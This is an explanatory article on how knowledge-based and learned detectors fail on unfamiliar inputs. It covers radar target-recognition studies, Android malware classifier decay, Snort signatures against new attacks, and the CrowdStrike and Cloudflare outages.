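Patriot's engineers wrote down the features of a hostile missile, whereas the developers of a learned target-recognition model supply labelled images, and training finds features that distinguish the labels. In 2021 an American general described the failure of one such model, an experimental US Air Force program for recognising surface-to-surface missiles. It performed well as long as conditions were perfect. When the data came from a different sensor with a steeper view, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

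### One officer's account

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in remarks that the news site Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The Air Force first fed the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

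The 90% figure was the program's own estimate of how often it was right, not a measured accuracy, so the story does not describe a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Someone who trusted that estimate would expect 10 errors in 100 answers and get about 75. Simpson found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and called the program "confidently wrong". He blamed the training data that the Air Force had chosen, not the algorithm.

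The only public evidence is this one officer's account, which Air Force Times repeated in 2026 without adding any details of the test. Simpson's published remarks leave out the type of sensor, the number of images, the accuracy on familiar data and the number of possible answers. Without the number of possible answers, the 25% figure is hard to interpret, because it is worse than chance if there are two and ten times better than chance if there are forty. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles also changed together, so it is unclear from the account which of them caused the failure.

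### How a new angle changes an image

Like the pump monitor that responded to a cable's hum, an image classifier will use any feature that predicts the label, such as the outline of a launcher, the length of its shadow or the texture of the ground beside it. If all the images come from one angle, training can't teach the classifier which features are visible from every direction and which are visible only from that angle. For example, an oblique photograph of a launcher shows its wheels and one side, while an overhead photograph shows mostly its top.

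For radar, some of the change is simple to calculate. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes that a moving antenna collects, and it works at night and through cloud. The depression angle θ is how steeply the radar looks down, with 0° being horizontal and 90° straight down. On flat ground, an object of height h hides a strip behind it from the radar:

shadow length = h/tan θ

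The top of the object is also closer to the radar than its base is, so it appears too far forward in the image, an effect called layover:

shift of the top towards the radar = h × tan θ

At 15°, a truck 3 metres high has a shadow of 11.2 metres and its roof shifts by 0.8 metres. At 60°, the shadow is 1.7 metres and the roof shifts by 5.2 metres. Even a fairly small change of angle may also move the strongest echoes to different parts of the vehicle, according to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025).

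The classifier still has to give the altered image one of the labels it was trained on, and it may do so with high confidence, as the digit network did with handwritten letters.

### Controlled tests with 40 vehicles

Researchers have since tested changes of angle one at a time, on radar images of known vehicles. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from a drone over five kinds of terrain at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. ConvNeXt, a widely used image network, correctly identified 96.0% of the vehicles when the training and test images came from the same mixture of conditions. The team then trained it only on images taken at 15° and tested it at the three steeper angles.

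In the single-author preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) ran a similar test on the same collection with a smaller training set of 230 images per vehicle type. The table shows both results alongside the geometry of the 3-metre truck. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

| Depression angle | Truck's shadow | Shift of its roof | Accuracy with 230 training images per type | Accuracy with about 600 per type |
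|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° (training angle) | 11.2 m | 0.8 m | 88.0% | not reported |
| 30° | 5.2 m | 1.7 m | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| 45° | 3.0 m | 3.0 m | 41.0% | 45.1% |
| 60° | 1.7 m | 5.2 m | 22.4% | 21.3% |

The network performed better at 30° with the larger training set but no better at 60°, although the two studies also differed in their training methods and test images. Adding more training images from the same angle may therefore do little to improve performance at a very different angle.

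Shaya then trained networks on all 14 combinations of one, two or three angles, keeping the total number of images fixed. Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, averaging 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Extra angles did not help. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% when tested at 45°, and one trained at both 30° and 60° scored 71.3%. Adding images taken at 15° to the 30° training set lowered the score to 63.9%, because half the training images then came from the more distant angle. Shaya did not test whether extra angles would help if each came with extra images.

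The easiest step was between 30° and 45°, with 71% to 72% accuracy in both directions. Geometry may explain this, since shadows change most between 15° and 30° and layover changes most between 45° and 60°, but neither study tested the cause.

In these experiments, changing the sensor lowered the score less than changing the viewing angle. When Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on one radar frequency band and tested it on another, it scored 88.4%. When they trained it on views from only one-sixth of the circle around each vehicle, it scored 21.1% on views from the rest. The change of angle is therefore a plausible main cause of the Air Force failure, though Simpson's two sensors may have differed by much more than a frequency band.

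### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Shaya also measured how much the networks relied on things other than the vehicle. The older MSTAR collection, which the US military released in the 1990s, contains ten types of military vehicle, and ConvNeXt scored 99.1% on it. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every training and test image, leaving only a 16-pixel border of ground. A network trained on these borders still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On the newer collection, the network scored 63.3% with the vehicle removed. The surroundings evidently differed enough between vehicle types that a network could often identify the type without seeing the vehicle.

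This shortcut fails when the terrain changes. ConvNeXt scored 96.8% on held-out images from the two simple scenes it was trained on, sandstone and bare soil, but 22.8% in city, factory and woodland scenes. Showing it only the vehicle raised its score in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained. Liu and colleagues point to other difficulties in those scenes, such as buildings and trees that hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes.

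Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It did no better in the new scenes than ConvNeXt, which had first been trained on ordinary photographs, and it relied on the background even more.

### When only some vehicles are missing

An army's library of reference images is usually complete for some vehicles and patchy for others. To imitate this, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60° and images of 10 other types only at 15°, then tested it at 60°. Its accuracy on those 10 types was 9.0%, worse than the 22.4% in the earlier experiment, in which no type had training images at 60°. It misidentified 89.5% of the images of the 10 types as one of the 30 types with training images at both angles.

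According to Shaya, the network had learned to treat a steep view as evidence for the 30 types it had seen from that angle. If a military's images from unusual angles are mostly of its own vehicles, a model trained on them could likewise treat an unusual angle as evidence that a vehicle is friendly. Overall test scores could hide the problem, since the network scored 68.6% on those 30 types.

Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the published results give only label counts, not the confidence attached to each label. They therefore support Simpson's account of the wrong answers better than his 90% figure.

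### Training on simulated images

Simulation can provide images that nobody has been able to collect. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) tried this with funding from the French defence ministry. They downloaded 3D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles and calculated how each would appear to a radar. They then trained networks only on the simulated images and tested them on the real ones.

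Networks trained with the first of two simulators scored 80.6%, those trained with the second 86.4%, and those trained with both 87.9%. Networks trained on real MSTAR images score about 99%. Both simulators used the same 3D models, so the gap of almost 6 points between them came from how each handled radar reflections. People chose the equations and simplifications in the simulators, so the simulators are written knowledge, and their errors carry over to the trained networks.

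Such results depend heavily on how closely the simulation matches the test. Another group's earlier method reached almost 95% accuracy with simulated vehicles carefully matched to the real ones, but fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test. The French team deliberately avoided such matching, but its simulated angles of 16° to 18° were still very close to the 15° of the real images, so its 87.9% accuracy was measured with almost no change in viewing angle.

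### Why more data is harder to get in war

A company developing driverless cars can send them out to film more streets, but armies often have many images of one kind, such as satellite or drone views, and very few of any other. Russian and Chinese missiles are also much harder to photograph from all sides than pedestrians are.

Even cooperative vehicles are expensive to record. Liu and colleagues hired civilian vehicles and sites, and eight people spent six months collecting the images. Another 16 then spent about four months labelling and checking them. Camus and colleagues consider it infeasible to measure every relevant combination of angle, radar, ground and vehicle equipment, because turrets turn, doors open and crews remove fuel tanks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament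 Research, as arguing that the battlefield will always vary more than the data behind an autonomous system.

A long war eases the shortage of training data. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes an expert who said that developers trained Ukraine's Hornet drones on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. Both collections are far larger than any in the radar studies, but they became available only after years of fighting and cover one enemy's equipment.

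The enemy can also change its appearance. Russian forces have repainted some of their trucks in conspicuous patterns, apparently to confuse recognition software. Radio Tavisupleba's *ზებრას შეფერილობის სატვირთო მანქანები*, a 2026 report in Georgian, quotes Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, who expects such measures to work only briefly. He said a person can easily recognise a painted truck, but developers would have to retrain the software on thousands of new images, and Russia could then change the paint again. Photographs already showed a second pattern. A representative of Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, said Ukraine was constantly adapting too, but gave no details.

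### Retraining, templates and warnings

Retraining can quickly repair a known gap in a learned model. In Shaya's library experiment, the complete types scored 68.6% with 115 images per type at 60°, compared with 22.4% when no type had any images at that angle. Simulation can be faster still. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) found that ignoring variation in the ground surface could lower accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. They simulated 30 different surfaces for each of 21,600 images in less than four hours on one graphics card, and networks trained on the resulting data scored 87% on real images.

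But somebody first has to find the gap, and it can't be detected from a model's reported confidence of 90%. Repairs may also be narrow. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that training on one kind of image distortion can bring a model up to human performance on that kind without improving it on any other. They were responding to the American general Mike Murray, who could not imagine a recognition system with the right training data failing to beat 90%.

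Hand-written templates also fail when the view changes. Before deep learning, engineers described targets by features such as their shape and the pattern of their strongest echoes. A template with an 11-metre shadow fits the 3-metre-tall truck at 15° but not at 60°. Engineers have an advantage here because they can calculate the shadow's length at any angle, but they can only correct for effects that they have thought of and can calculate. A program that always returns the best-matching template will also name the wrong vehicle if the right one has no template. Similarly, Patriot's programmed criteria for a missile fitted a descending jet.

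The benchmark by Liu and colleagues allows a partial comparison of knowledge-based and data-driven methods. One of its hybrids, LDSF, combines a neural network with a graph of the points on a vehicle that reflect radar. LDSF scored 29.7% in new scenes, compared with 16.5% for ConvNeXt, but at new depression angles it scored 28.3% and ConvNeXt 43.1%. The graph may have helped LDSF separate vehicles from their surroundings. However, a network without the graph, which also learned to outline targets, scored 33.6% in new scenes. LDSF also used the phase of the radar signal, which is very sensitive to angle, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the knowledge in the graph.

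Military systems normally have the angle of each image, so Shaya proposes an explicit check for unfamiliar angles. It would calculate how far the image's angle is from that of the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This check does not require a better network, but Shaya has not tested it, and it would not detect new paint or terrain. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, instead combine many models trained on simulated images so that the system can reject unknown targets.

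### Evidence from the battlefield

No independent measurement of recognition accuracy in combat from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. The closest figures come from a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, which drew on dozens of interviews and is cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. According to the report, automatic guidance over the last stretch of flight raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. That is an improvement in steering, and gives little evidence of whether software can identify a target. The report also put the average range of target recognition in combat at one kilometre, up from 300 metres, but did not include how often the identifications were right.

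According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven, an American targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

The same article quotes Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who said in 2026 that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate, though an unflattering one. He thought the technology worked well in large offensives, where targets are in the open. He also said that a human operator at his company always gives the command to strike.

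## Detecting cyberattacks that nobody has seen before

People who write malicious software have a constant reason to make it unfamiliar, whereas an unfamiliar view in target recognition may be accidental. Both knowledge-based and learned detectors catch some new attacks, but far fewer than familiar ones. Most of their failures produce no alarm, so an operator cannot tell a missed attack from the absence of one.

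### Signatures, anomaly detectors and classifiers

A signature is a written description of a known attack. Snort, a widely used program for inspecting network traffic, compares messages with a large set of signatures, which it calls rules. A harmless example looks like this:

```
alert tcp any any -> any 80 (msg:"Request for retired test page"; content:"/old-test-page"; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

| Part of the rule | Meaning |
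|---|---|
| alert | The action: warn the operator |
| tcp | The communication protocol of the message |
| any any -> any 80 | From any address and port, to any address on port 80, the usual port for unencrypted web pages |
| msg | The text of the warning |
| content | The characters that the message must contain |
| sid, rev | The rule's number and version |

The rule fires on every message that meets these conditions, including one sent when an employee clicks an old bookmark. If no rule fires, an operator who concludes that there is no attack is making the closed-world assumption.

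An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and needs no examples of attacks. Suppose that an office computer sends 200 megabytes a night on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A very simple detector calculates how unusual each night's volume x is:

z = (x − 200)/30

The detector raises an alert when z, the number of standard deviations by which the volume of data a computer sends exceeds its average, is above 3. For this computer, that means more than 290 megabytes. One night it sends 900 megabytes, and z is about 23. A thief may be copying files, or an administrator may have started a new backup. An attack that does not change the volume does not affect z.

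The third approach is a classifier trained on files that people have labelled malicious or benign. One example is Drebin, an Android malware detector that Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-examined in *TESSERACT*. Drebin lists features of each app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls, and records each feature as present (1) or absent (0). Training gives every feature a weight. If the weights of an app's features add up to more than a threshold, Drebin labels the app malware. A feature that appeared in no training file has no weight, so it cannot affect the result.

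Attackers can change their inputs to escape both written signatures and learned detectors.

### Old rules against new attacks

Many researchers had claimed that signatures cannot detect attacks newer than the signatures. Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested this by running 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. Of these attacks, 183 were newer than the rules, and the rule writers could have known about the other 173. Holm called the newer attacks zero-days to the rule set, although "zero-day" normally refers to an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

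Snort detected 17% of the new attacks (about 31) and 54% of the older ones. The new attacks it caught requested files or commands that rule writers already treated as sensitive, contained runs of instructions that do nothing, or interacted with a login mechanism. New attacks often share such parts with earlier ones, so a rule written for one attack can match another.

Snort's rule writers had noticed the same thing. In *Zero day attack protection*, a mailing-list message from the company that maintained Snort, Esler (2013) wrote that the rule team "quite often" came across a vulnerability that an existing rule already covered. If the rule needed no change, the team added a reference to the new vulnerability. Esler gave no figures, and he was describing his own company's product.

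The 17% detection rate falls to a conservative estimate of 8.2%, or about 15 attacks, when Holm accounts for how often the matching rules would raise false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them. Broad rules catch more new attacks but also flag more harmless traffic. Patriot's designers faced a similar choice with their criteria for anti-radiation missiles.

The 54% detection rate for older attacks shows that a rule set may miss an attack even when its writers could have known about it. Someone has to write a rule for the attack, and operators may switch that rule off if it fires too often. The figures come from one program with one outdated rule set, so the gap between the rates for old and new attacks is more informative than either rate alone.

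### Unusual does not mean malicious

Anomaly detectors need no description of an attack to detect it, so they seem better suited to new attacks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), network-security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson questioned whether they are. Researchers had published a great many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but hardly anyone used them on working networks, even though machine learning was succeeding in other fields.

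Sommer and Paxson argued that learned systems are better at finding what resembles past examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary messages, so it only has to decide which group a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and flags anything sufficiently different. This requires another closed-world assumption, that the examples cover nearly everything normal, but traffic varies enormously even within a single network. They therefore thought learning was better suited to finding variations on known attacks.

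Sommer and Paxson also stressed that unusual activity need not be malicious. The operator of the office computer needs to know whether somebody is stealing files, but a z of 23 shows only that the activity is unusual. They called this difference between a statistical result and its practical meaning a semantic gap. A Snort alert at least includes a message about what the rule was written to find, so the operator knows what to check. Mistakes also have worse consequences in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. A shopper can ignore a poor book recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage.

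The argument is weaker where normal behaviour is very regular. If a controller in a waterworks has exchanged the same few messages with the same two computers for years, almost any other message is worth investigating. Sommer and Paxson themselves advised researchers to choose narrow tasks.

### Twenty attacks among a million events

False alarms matter even more because attacks are rare. Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 events, of which 20 are attacks. It detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events.

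true alerts = 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20

false alerts = 999,980 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

share of alerts that are real = 20/10,020 ≈ 0.2%

An analyst would have to open about 500 alerts to find one attack, and checking all the alerts at five minutes each would take 835 hours. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add less than one true alert. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, or one false alarm per 50,000 harmless events.

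Because most network traffic is harmless, a system with 99% detection and 1% false alarms can still produce more false alerts than real ones. Security researchers call the mistake of expecting most alerts to be real the base-rate fallacy, and Pendlebury and colleagues mention it as a known problem in intrusion detection. Harmless cases also outnumbered real threats for Patriot in 2003, so its few errors made up a large share of its shots.

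The arithmetic applies to all three kinds of detector, but a signature that requires a long, distinctive string can have a very low false-alarm rate. An anomaly detector with a fixed threshold produces some false alarms even when nothing has changed. If the nightly volumes in the office example followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would flag about 0.135% of ordinary nights, or about 1,350 false alerts per million measurements.

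### Testing a classifier on the future

Classifiers for Android malware once appeared to be nearly perfect, with published F1 scores as high as 0.99. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged files that really are malware, with recall, the share of malware that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Pendlebury and colleagues suspected that flawed tests had inflated these scores. They retested Drebin and another classifier, MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Researchers had usually mixed apps from all dates before splitting them into training and test sets. Under that procedure, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the classifiers on 2014 apps and tested them on 2015 and 2016 apps, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

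Mixing the dates makes the test easier because malware comes in families of closely related programs. The training set is likely to contain at least one member of every family in the test set, and a classifier trained on one member can often recognise the others. In use, the classifier also has to classify programs from families that did not exist when it was trained. The gap between the two scores supports Sommer and Paxson's view that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training examples than at finding new kinds.

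The study's main rule was that every training file must be older than every test file. The study also required benign and malicious test files to come from the same period. Otherwise, a classifier might merely learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by checking for system functions that older versions of Android lacked.

The last requirement was a realistic share of malware in the test set, which the researchers put at 10% for Android after comparing estimates from 6% to 18.8%. When MaMaDroid was trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, its F1 score was 0.32 if 10% of the training and test apps were malware and 0.96 if 90% were. The score of 0.96 is barely better than the 0.95 a program would get by labeling every app in that test set malware, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1.

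The ranking of the classifiers changed too. Drebin did better in the first few months, so a test covering only those months would have favoured it. But it decayed faster than a deep-learning system that used the same features, and it averaged 0.58 over the two years, compared with 0.64 for the deep-learning system.

### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

Later datasets cover a much longer period. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, but omits 2015 because its source had too few usable records for that year. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, contains 858,859 apps from the same years. It adds records of what each app did when it ran and a map of which functions in its code call which others.

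Both teams trained LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, on their oldest apps and then left it unchanged. The LAMDA team trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year to test the model under familiar conditions. The McNdroid team trained on apps from 2013 and used those from 2014 for the familiar test. Their results below use features read from an app's files without running it.

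| Apps in the test | Malware missed (LAMDA) | Benign apps flagged (LAMDA) | F1 (LAMDA) | F1 (McNdroid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

In the LAMDA test, the classifier missed far more malware over time but raised fewer false alarms, so an operator who saw only the alerts might have thought it was improving. Three other methods, including a neural network, missed between 64% and 70% of the malware from 2018 to 2025. Results varied widely from year to year, and some classifiers in the McNdroid tests did slightly better on the later years than on 2016 and 2017.

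LightGBM's detection rate fell from 98% to 36%, a little over a third of its original rate. Snort's detection rate on attacks newer than its rules was a little under a third of its rate on older ones. The two tests involved different kinds of attack and different lengths of time, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, the results give no reason to think that a learned detector handles new attacks much better than written rules do if nobody updates either.

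Attackers were only partly responsible for the decline. Kamol and colleagues found that benign apps had changed more than malicious ones since 2013, especially in the structure of their code, probably because Android and developers' habits had changed. Their classifier also had no inputs for anything Android introduced after 2013, because the team took its list of file features from that year's training apps. The list contained 2,390 features after the team removed those that hardly varied.

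Letting LightGBM also use an app's behaviour and code structure raised its best F1 score for 2018 to 2025 from 0.36 to 0.48. The team also trained a separate classifier on each kind of evidence and measured how often the three agreed. Agreement fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below 0 in 2024, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct labels, so operators could perhaps treat a fall like this as a sign that a detector is out of date.

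The rate of decay depends heavily on the data. On an older collection called API Graph, the score of a LightGBM model trained on apps from 2012 fell only from 0.86 in 2013 to 0.68 in 2015–2018. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) points out that many papers on Android malware sampled their own datasets, which makes their results hard to compare. Haque and colleagues also aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, which inflates precision. With the first row's error rates, about 97% of alerts would be correct in a balanced test, compared with about 80% if malware made up 10% of apps.

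The labels in all these studies come from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. The researchers count an app as benign if no product flags it and as malware if at least four do. They discard apps flagged by one to three products, which removes many of the doubtful cases. Malware that every product missed is still labelled benign, so a classifier that caught it would be marked wrong. The studies therefore measure how well classifiers detect malware that is new to them but that other detectors have since recognised. The labels also do not record whether an app's author used AI, so the results for recent years cannot show whether AI-assisted malware is harder to detect.

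### Updating the detector

According to *Trident* (2026), the usual remedy for concept drift is active learning. At regular intervals, experts label a selection of new files, often those least like the training data, and developers retrain the classifier on them. Retraining only when the error rate rises would take less work, but measuring errors requires correct labels. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) explains that these labels usually arrive late in malware detection.

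Kamol and colleagues tested two methods with 400 new labels a month. Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.87 on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 0.71 on apps from 2018 to 2025. The other method, CADE, scored 0.52 and 0.21. LightGBM without retraining scored 0.40 and 0.36, so new labels evidently do not help much unless the method uses them well.

Retraining can also replace one kind of error with another. *CITADEL* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports that after 2017 Chen and colleagues' detector increasingly labelled benign apps in the LAMDA collection as malware. It missed almost no malware, but only because it flagged so many apps. The score of 0.71 on McNdroid does not rule out a similar problem there, because a program that flags everything scores 0.67 if half the test apps are malware. The extended edition of the earlier study, *TESSERACT* (2024), also found that retrained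 classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

Signatures also need updates, but an analyst can write a new signature from a single example of an attack, whereas a classifier may need hundreds of new labels a month. Both kinds of update have to reach users quickly, and a faulty one can disable the computers it was meant to protect.

### Sending uncertain files to an analyst

A detector can also decline to classify a file and send it to an analyst. This fallback, called rejection or selective classification, depends on an uncertainty score for each answer. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested it on Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained ten classifiers on 67,953 apps from 2021, retrained them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured the results over 30 months.

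They also set each detector to refer about 400 apps a month for review. At the start of each month, they chose the uncertainty threshold that would have produced 400 referrals a month over the previous six months. On average, 400 apps made up 11.7% of a month's new apps, but the share ranged from 7% to 24% because the number of new apps in the dataset varied between 5,600 and 1,700 a month.

If an analyst needs half an hour for each app, 400 referrals take 200 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job. The 400 apps that experts label for retraining are counted separately, though some may also be referrals. Real detectors may have to check far more files than the dataset contains. Herzog and colleagues cite the antivirus company Kaspersky, which found 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025, or about 68,000 a month. The workload can also exceed the plan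 when files change, because using a threshold based on past months may lead to many more referrals.

For most of the classifiers, rejection lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps. This can happen even when the error rate falls. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 apps are malware. The classifier correctly flags 80 of them, misses 20 and wrongly flags 20 benign apps, for an F1 score of 0.80. It then refers 50 apps to an analyst: 40 correct detections, 5 misses and 5 false alarms. That leaves 40 correct detections, 15 misses and 15 false alarms, so the F1 score falls to 0.73, while the overall error rate drops from 4.0% to 3.2%.

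The system may still protect users just as well even though the F1 score for the remaining apps is lower. The analyst will probably recognise most of the 40 malicious apps, and may catch the 5 that the classifier missed. But the analyst has spent most of their time checking answers that were already right.

Confident errors are more serious because nobody reviews them. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centres of the groups it learned in training, on the assumption that errors lie far away. Herzog and colleagues found that its errors were concentrated among files at typical distances, where its confidence was high. The Air Force's target-recognition program had the same fault.

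Some methods benefited from rejection. Transcendent compares each new file with labelled examples of its predicted class and rejects files that fit poorly. All four versions the researchers tested benefited at every workload from 50 to 400 referrals a month. The classifier with the highest F1 score was never the one whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones, so a buyer who compares detectors only by F1 score could choose one that is poor at referring its own mistakes.

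Every method's F1 score also declined over the 30 months, despite the monthly retraining. When the researchers ran some of the methods on three older datasets, their scores declined mildly on one and not at all on the other two.

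## Two security updates that stopped the systems they protected

The constant updates that detectors need can themselves cause failures. On 19 July 2024, a set of written rules from the company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. On 18 November 2025, a file that fed a learned model at Cloudflare made many websites unreachable. Cloudflare routes roughly 20% of global web traffic, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). Both outages began because hand-written code relied on an unstated assumption about how many inputs there would be, not because a rule or a model misjudged an attack.

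### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe programs starting and files changing. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor's learned models arrive with each new version of the sensor. Between versions, the company sends "Rapid Response Content", a set of written heuristics separate from the models. Falcon is therefore a hybrid, but the update that failed belonged to its knowledge-based part.

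Engineers write these heuristics by filling in templates that programmers have built into the sensor. Each template has a fixed set of fields, and the engineer gives each field a pattern to match. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for attacks that misuse named pipes, which programs on a computer use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the code that collected the data supplied only 20 values.

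A smaller, made-up template shows why this did no harm at first. It has fields for the program, the pipe and the user, but the code supplies only the program and the pipe. A rule for any program, the pipe "test" and any user works, because "any" matches everything and the software never needs to look up the user. If an engineer changes the user field to "guest", the software tries to read a third value that does not exist.

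CrowdStrike's tests and its first rules all had a wildcard, meaning "any", in field 21. The people who chose the data for the 12 fixed cases in the automated tests had put a wildcard there every time. The stress test also passed, because its rule matched every possible value. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub*, updates released between 8 and 24 April also worked as expected on customers' computers, but like the tests, they were evidence only about the first 20 fields.

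On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules for the template, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. A checking program, the Content Validator, approved them because it compared them with the template's definition and not with the code that supplied the data. The next time Windows notified the sensor of pipe activity, the sensor tried to read the twenty-first entry in a list of 20 memory addresses, which is called an out-of-bounds read. It used the number stored just past the end of the list as an address. That number passed the code's check for empty addresses but pointed to no valid memory, so Windows crashed.

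The same mistake in an ordinary program would normally crash only that program, but an invalid read in the kernel can crash the whole computer. Falcon's driver loads early in startup, so many machines repeatedly restarted and crashed.

CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later (Tokar, *The 21st Field*, 2026), but this did not restore computers that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online.

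### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare's proxy servers receive requests on behalf of websites, check them and pass them on. One check, Bot Management, uses a learned model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, or bot. Website owners can write rules that use the score, for example to block bots. A feature file lists the model's inputs. A database query generated a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every server so that the model could keep up with new bots.

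In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. Until then, only one database's columns were visible to the account running the query. The new permissions also made visible an underlying database with a table of the same name, so the query returned that table's columns too, which filled the feature file with duplicates.

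The proxy reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the model used about 60. The bad files exceeded the limit, so they must have held more than three times the usual number of features. Cloudflare wrote that the number of rows had more than doubled, but doubling would give only about 120 features, and Cloudflare did not explain the rest of the increase.

Falcon did not check the length of its list, but Cloudflare's software did check the number of features and correctly returned an error. The programmers had written the next step as though loading the file could never fail, with a command that stops the program on an error. The proxy therefore crashed, and visitors saw an error page. A pump monitor that detects a reading of 80 and then switches itself off would have the same defect, a range check without a fallback.

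Some customers were still using an older version of the proxy, which failed silently. It kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by rejecting scores below some threshold turned away many genuine visitors, because their rules also blocked zeros that only meant the model had not worked. Customers whose rules ignored the score noticed nothing.

### How the Cloudflare failure spread

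Cloudflare was changing the permissions on one part of the database cluster at a time. At first, only some parts produced bad files, so every five minutes the whole network received either a good file or a bad one. The network repeatedly failed and recovered until every part of the cluster was producing bad files. Changing the database gradually did not limit the damage, because each file still went to the whole network within moments.

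It also made the fault harder to diagnose. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because the system had recovered by itself, which is unusual after an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to fail at the same time, and this strengthened their suspicion.

Other products that depended on the proxy failed too, including a data store and a login service. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare bot-screening tool that was also down. At 14:24 engineers stopped the new files, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

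The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) observed server errors across Cloudflare-dependent services from about 11:30. This independently supports the timing and the symptoms, but ThousandEyes cites Cloudflare's own review for the root cause.

### Were these just ordinary bugs?

One could argue that both outages came from ordinary software bugs and reveal nothing about knowledge-based or data-driven systems. Neither outage started with a wrong result from a rule or model, and a payroll program can also read past the end of a list or mishandle an error.

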